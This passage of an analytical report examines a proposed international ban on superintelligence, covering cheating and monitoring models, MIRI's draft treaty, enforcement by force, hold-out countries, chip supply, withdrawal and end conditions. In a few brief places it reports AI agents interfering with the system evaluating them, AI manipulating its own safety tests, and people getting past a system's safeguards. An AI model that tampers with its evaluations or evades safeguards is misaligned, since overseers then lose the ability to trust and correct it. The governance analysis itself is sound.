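| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The final stretch to AI better than any expert takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
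| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |

Matched safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. Without it, the follower's safety work in the example proceeds at half the leader's speed. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, the chance of catastrophe fell by about a third when the follower matched the leader's safety effort. Applying the same cut to the risk in the example raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries will then pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The example stops applying at the 31.8 months reached with cheaper monitoring, because after that the 36-month pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up.

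No evidence supports most of the inputs. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and a 12-month window for responding to a breakout by the leader. The six-month lead and the initial 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from them to get the 81 percent figure for diffusion. Gan presents the date as a consequence of these inputs, not as an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

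The finding that the window shrinks depends on far fewer assumptions. If the frontier stays frozen while the follower's research capacity keeps growing, each later breakout takes less time, until there is almost no time left to respond. Gan tried closer rivals, unequal stakes and other definitions of a decisive lead, and the window shrank in every case that had one to begin with. Plan A would hold AI at the level of top experts for five years, so its designers need an answer to the shrinking window.

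One answer is to stop compute from growing. If research capacity stayed constant, the follower's catch-up time in the model would no longer shrink as the pause went on. MIRI's draft would let its council limit chip production, and this is a good argument for doing so. But better algorithms would have much the same effect as more chips, so catch-up time would still shrink unless research slowed too.

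The example may overstate how fast a cheater could move. It assumes the follower can run its entire normal programme in secret, although inspectors would presumably be watching most of its chips. If the follower could use only 3 percent of its compute, its own research would run at about 17 percent of normal speed under Gan's assumption about returns to compute. In the simple formula, *u* would rise from 3.9 to 22.5 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 24, even if the follower absorbed the leader's ideas as quickly as before. An accurate count of chips would therefore delay a cheater considerably.

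Gan also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the same example, a leader that waited all 36 months before restarting would still be first to build AI better than the best human experts. The follower therefore gains little by cheating if all that matters is reaching that level first, but a great deal if a few months of superiority are enough to cripple a rival.

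Other omissions make agreement look easier than it is. Gan includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, and a leak to the follower would speed up diffusion and shorten the window further. The countries in the model also don't bargain over terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a basic tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. This tension could make real talks fail before anyone calculated a response window. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, a race is also possible, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

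### Closer rivals

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is, because letting both sides get the technology at about the same time preserves the balance of power. Gan finds that agreements between near equals are harder to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, at the start of the pause it would need 4.4 months to catch up by cheating. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for. If the two were exactly level, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead, so cooperation would be possible only if a short lead didn't matter. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if it took a 12-month lead to be decisive, but would never start if six months were enough.

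Both arguments can be right. Near equals have more reason to want a truce and less time to react if it fails.

The baseline example probably understates how strong China is. In it, the follower's own research runs only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a seventh as many AI chips as the United States, measured in H100-equivalents, which under Gan's assumptions would support research at about 38 percent of the leader's speed. In Gan's results for followers of roughly that strength, cooperation lasts until somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. Chip counts are a crude measure, since much of each country's compute goes to customers and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Still, the figure of 18.9 months assumes a weak follower.

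### What optimists and pessimists assume

Martin and Kelly consider mutual restraint rational for both states. Their paper *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. In the starting version, which has only one round, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other.

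Such results follow largely from the payoffs that go in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, shows this well. Call the value of winning *W* and the cost of catastrophe *D*, both measured against a mutual pause. If a country builds superintelligence while its rival pauses, it loses control with probability *q* and otherwise wins. Building is worse than pausing when

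*q* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

This has the same form as the detection formula, because a chance of catastrophe deters a cheater just as a chance of detection does. It is also the earlier race model with a different starting point. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50 percent before anyone prefers to pause. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 percent.

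Hunter Ash, one of two pessimists the post answers, argues that building a superintelligence, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as using it. A state that held back would have nothing left to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. Ash implicitly treats catastrophe as no worse than defeat. Ash also overlooks the months before the system is finished, when other states could still respond if they knew about it.

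The other is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose objection is harder to answer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as arguing that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a delay of months could leave them behind permanently. The more they feared AI, the more they would be tempted to cheat, and he expects breakout to be too easy in a tight race. One reader of the post added that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make *W* enormous too.

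How much a country would gain by winning the race is disputed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. If he is right, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion, and winning is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposes. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a false belief in a decisive weapon could be as dangerous as an actual weapon.

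In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants a pact that would work even if the pessimists are right about the rivalry. The two governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or trying to manipulate its own safety tests. If the signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, specified work would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and, in line with the detection formula, wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice.

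This would be easier to sign than an immediate halt, since neither side gives up anything on the first day. But the restrictions would take effect late, when AI is nearly powerful enough to be decisive, cheating offers the largest gain and there is probably the least time to respond. Some of the signs may already have appeared. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he pointed to accelerating AI-assisted research and to OpenAI's agents interfering with the system that was evaluating them. A rival would also need access to a company's internal records to see most of these signs, and states are least likely to accept that kind of inspection.

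### How beliefs about risk change the calculation

These models represent political will with *q* and *D*, the danger that a leader sees in building superintelligence. The more danger a leader sees, the less a successful breakout is worth. Suppose that winning is 10 better than a mutual pause, catastrophe is 90 worse, and a cheater who is detected loses 5 and has the project stopped before it becomes dangerous. Undetected cheating is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* more than a mutual pause.

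| Risk of catastrophe, as the leader sees it | Expected prize for undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% |
| 5% | 5 | 50% |
| 8% | 2 | 29% |
| 10% | 0 | None |

A campaign that raised a leader's estimate from 5 to 8 percent would deter cheating as much as increasing the inspectors' chance of detecting it from 29 to 50 percent.

When the perceived risk is above 10 percent, this leader is in a trust dilemma and needs inspection only for reassurance that the rival has stopped. If defeat would be as bad as victory would be good, a leader who sees a 12 percent risk must be at least 81 percent sure of that before stopping too. At a 20 percent risk, 44 percent is enough, but a leader who thinks defeat would be three times as bad as victory would be good needs 62 percent. Weaker verification is therefore acceptable if both leaders are frightened. If only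 one is, inspectors have to reassure that one and deter the other.

Campaigners could also accidentally make cheating look more rewarding. A warning that superintelligence could overpower any army is frightening, but it also makes the technology attractive to a leader who expects to control it. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI while its rival feels insecure. He adds that the US government has relatively little influence over this, because companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

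Fear can weaken an agreement in another way. In Gan's main example, governments see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race. If the chance is 28 percent, a pause is worth less to them and they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If it is 80 percent, the leader would rather leave a rival's breakout unanswered than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it, however good the inspectors are. Governments this afraid of racing would need some other way to punish a cheater. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race looks survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4.

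## Countries that stay out, enforcement and ending the ban

A single country outside the agreement could build the superintelligence that all the others had agreed not to build. Some governments would probably refuse to join, at least at first. Even the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took 22 years to gain universal membership. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain how it could work with some countries outside it.

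### Holding back countries that do not join

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft by Scher and colleagues, argues that a ban could work without every country joining if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out. A country that stayed out would then have too few chips for a frontier training run and nowhere to rent more. The coalition would need the United States, China, and places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential steps in chip production.

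Members could use the coalition's data centres, under supervision, for permitted work. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would cover much of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. Members would also refuse to import AI services from those countries. Otherwise, companies in member countries might lose customers to uninspected foreign rivals and lobby their governments to leave the coalition.

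This would probably be enough for most countries, which own few AI chips and depend on trade with the United States, China or both. But the team accepts that a hold-out could do damage without training a frontier model itself. It could take in researchers who wanted to continue, host a member's secret project, or develop algorithms that need fewer chips. Members would therefore forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. A centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs is a precedent for this.

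The team's claim that hold-outs' existing chips would gradually wear out is less convincing. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, more than 95 percent would still work after ten years. About 18 percent of the AI compute sold between 2022 and 2025, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, went to countries other than the United States and China. A hold-out with only 20,000 H100-equivalents would need two years to match the largest training run so far, but could pass MIRI's limit in a day and a half. The coalition would have to recruit the countries that already own many chips before it could rely on export controls against the rest.

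### A hold-out that makes its own chips

MIRI's plan has China as a founding member. If China refused to join, the United States and its allies could try to hold it back by denying it chips and the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, June 2026) estimated how long that might work. Based on the experience of the Dutch manufacturer ASML, it forecast that China would make immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in the late 2030s.

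The first part of that forecast was soon in doubt. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews, relays a July report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines and would deliver the first to three Chinese chipmakers within the year. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a few deliveries do not yet amount to commercial-scale production. Still, chipmakers can use such machines to make chips only a generation or two behind Nvidia's. Li's *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (2026) describes how Huawei backs the suppliers and connects them with chipmakers.

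China could defeat a ban without catching up with Nvidia. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reports that domestic chips make up more than half of the Chinese market, but that developers still rely on Nvidia for their most demanding work. Epoch AI put Huawei's output at up to 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million from Nvidia. That output would be enough to match the largest training run so far in about five weeks. Even if export controls kept China behind the United States, they could not keep its training runs below any limit that a ban would set.

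A ban could therefore work without most countries, but not without China or the United States, which has far more chips than China.

### From a complaint to an air strike

Scher and colleagues set out what members could do about a suspected violation, starting with diplomacy:

1. A member raises its concern with the suspected country and the council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
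2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection, and the suspect must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips and destroying its data centres by military force.

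Countries that stay out would mostly face the last two steps, and in an emergency members could go straight to force. A government that used force would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or try to overthrow the other government. The remaining members would promise not to retaliate.

These rules would restrain small countries far more than the two largest members. The United States and China could each veto an inspection or a finding against itself. Neither could veto a Protective Action, because any member with credible evidence may act without the council's approval. The council would review the action only afterwards. If the United States or China had carried out the attack, that country could block a ruling that it had gone too far.

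The draft also sets a low threshold for action. Any unauthorised training above its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even a run small enough to do on a thousand H100s. Force must be "necessary and proportionate". That ought to rule out bombing a university over one illegal training run, but each government would judge for itself whether force met that standard.

### Whether threats of force would start a war

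In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre in a country outside the agreement, even if that country had nuclear weapons. Critics called this incendiary and pointed out that governments have occasionally attacked nuclear sites but have never signed a treaty to bomb anyone who built a reactor. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that an alliance threatening non-signatories would be extraordinary.

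Scher and colleagues reply that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons already involve force. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues would rather put the threat of force in writing, because a clear threat deters better and written terms can limit the use of force.

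Their examples are good evidence that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but much weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea has them and has faced heavy sanctions instead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge did not stop its weapons programme. Force can also backfire. Yudkowsky says Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it drove Iraq to start a more determined programme in secret.

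How much risk of war a government should accept depends on how dangerous it believes AI is. Suppose an illegal project has a 20 percent chance of producing a superintelligence if nobody stops it, and a nuclear war would be half as bad as human extinction. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the project carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, so a strike that stops it is worthwhile only if the strike has less than a 4 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, that limit rises to 36 percent. Two governments with these different beliefs could both support a ban and still disagree strongly about how to enforce it.

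The threat of force is believable against a small country that stays out, but much less so between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would shut them down permanently. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Governments could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. All three would make a strike less necessary, but they would also give a rival power over a country's AI services during a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan.

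### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, but a member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these demands go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want leaving to be hard because one departure could restart the race.

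A powerful country might refuse to join an agreement it could leave only by giving up its AI industry, or it might join and later ignore that condition. Lennart Finke addresses this problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper on how such agreements should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke thinks they would be more likely to break the agreement if it left them too little freedom.

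Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If a hold-out has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and has just started building a data centre for them, he wants members to be free to resume their own work before the data centre is finished. The fastest large frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might let the hold-out catch up. Most treaties require more notice; four months falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

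This reasoning depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes that a run at the limit would need roughly a whole frontier data centre. Under MIRI's limit, a country outside the treaty could finish a run in a month with a thousand chips in an existing building, so even a four-month notice period would be too long. The argument also no longer applies if every country capable of frontier development joins, and in that case Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

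### Deciding when to relax the limits

Most supporters of a ban want it to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely, so someone has to recognise when that is. Finke examined eight earlier arrangements for guidance, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone treaties. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave, as the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

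Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, from most to least important:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition reflects the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI any safer.
- **Sovereignty:** how much freedom it leaves to each member.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that somebody has met it.
- **Precedent:** whether something similar has worked before.

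He puts accuracy first on the assumption that leaders fear AI about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Less frightened governments would give more weight to their own freedom. These are his ratings:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| End of a fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
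| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be decided later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed end date for the ban is easy to check but has no connection with safety. Companies that expected the ban to end could spend its last year preparing to race. A period without incidents is also poor evidence that ending the ban would be safe, because only today's systems would be in use, and their good record would show little about superintelligence. Someone who wanted the ban to continue could also deliberately cause an incident.

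Progress on safety is the right thing to measure, but it is also the hardest. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but they might reject its answer if they worried about different dangers or were more willing to take risks. They could instead give the experts a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs.

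Practical tests can also mislead, so a ban that ended after one good result could end too soon. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Since nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the ban by two years or let it end.

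The arrangement is sensible except for what happens in a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the ban to expire. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to raise them, so either could keep the ban in place by refusing. Negotiators would probably fight as hard over the deadlock rule as over the limits.

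### Until it is safe, or for ever

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their ban. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in their field and broadly agree on which methods work. There should be strong protections against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project should do the development. But American and Chinese leaders would make the final decision. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would also require strong public support, but it doesn't specify which countries' publics would count or who would measure their support.

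A permanent ban, like the one in Sanders's bill, avoids these arguments because nobody has to certify that superintelligence is safe. Companies would also have less reason to keep teams and chips ready for the ban to end. But it would be harder to persuade leaders who expect great benefits from superintelligence and would accept only a delay.

No treaty can guarantee a permanent ban, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows members to end any treaty by common consent. A single member might also try to withdraw by claiming that circumstances had changed fundamentally, for example because a country outside the treaty was about to overtake everyone.

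### Lives and growth forgone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case that waiting costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked for people might cure most diseases and even ageing. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when

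(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. In many of his model's cases, he favours moving quickly to human-level AI and pausing briefly before full deployment. MIRI wants to stop well before that point. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

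In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds this position abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. But supporters of a ban can also use Bostrom's basic comparison. At 170,000 deaths a day, at most 62 million people, about 0.76 percent of the world's population, would die because of a year's delay. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to cut it by about 15 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could justify a halt of up to 13 years this way, but not the decades that MIRI has in mind.

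That calculation overstates the harm of a ban by assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day. It also leaves out everyone not yet born, as Bostrom's paper deliberately does. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely.

Scher and colleagues reply that much of the benefit would survive, because their draft spares existing models, specialised research and approved medical projects. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, offers some evidence for this. It won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, and Google DeepMind trained it with far less compute than the draft allows. But nobody knows whether such tools, or superintelligence, could cure ageing. The economic loss is just as uncertain. Finke assumes that unrestricted AI would bring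 a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, but that is a forecast, whereas the losses to AI companies and their investors would begin at once.

### Who would be watched

Most people would notice little of the monitoring, because few individuals own more than 16 H100s and the draft exempts smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already station inspectors in private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently assigns two inspectors to each American nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors on site. The evidence for this reply is solid for data centres.

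It does not cover AI researchers, whom officials would interview and track. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight. Those safeguards may work in a country with independent courts, but a government that already spies on its scientists would gain another excuse to do so. Monitoring would also have to cover more people and smaller computers if algorithms kept improving.

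### Power in two capitals

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the whole agreement without the consent of any other member. The others could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, any member could block an amendment by rejecting it. The new rule would make the agreement much easier to adapt to fast-moving technology. But to join, countries such as India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, would have to accept limits that the United States and China could rewrite at any time.

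Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about a system nobody has built. It also supports a ban in general rather than letting two governments run it. Negotiators could let the United States and China keep their vetoes over inspections on their own territory and still give other members a vote on amendments, though decisions would be slower.
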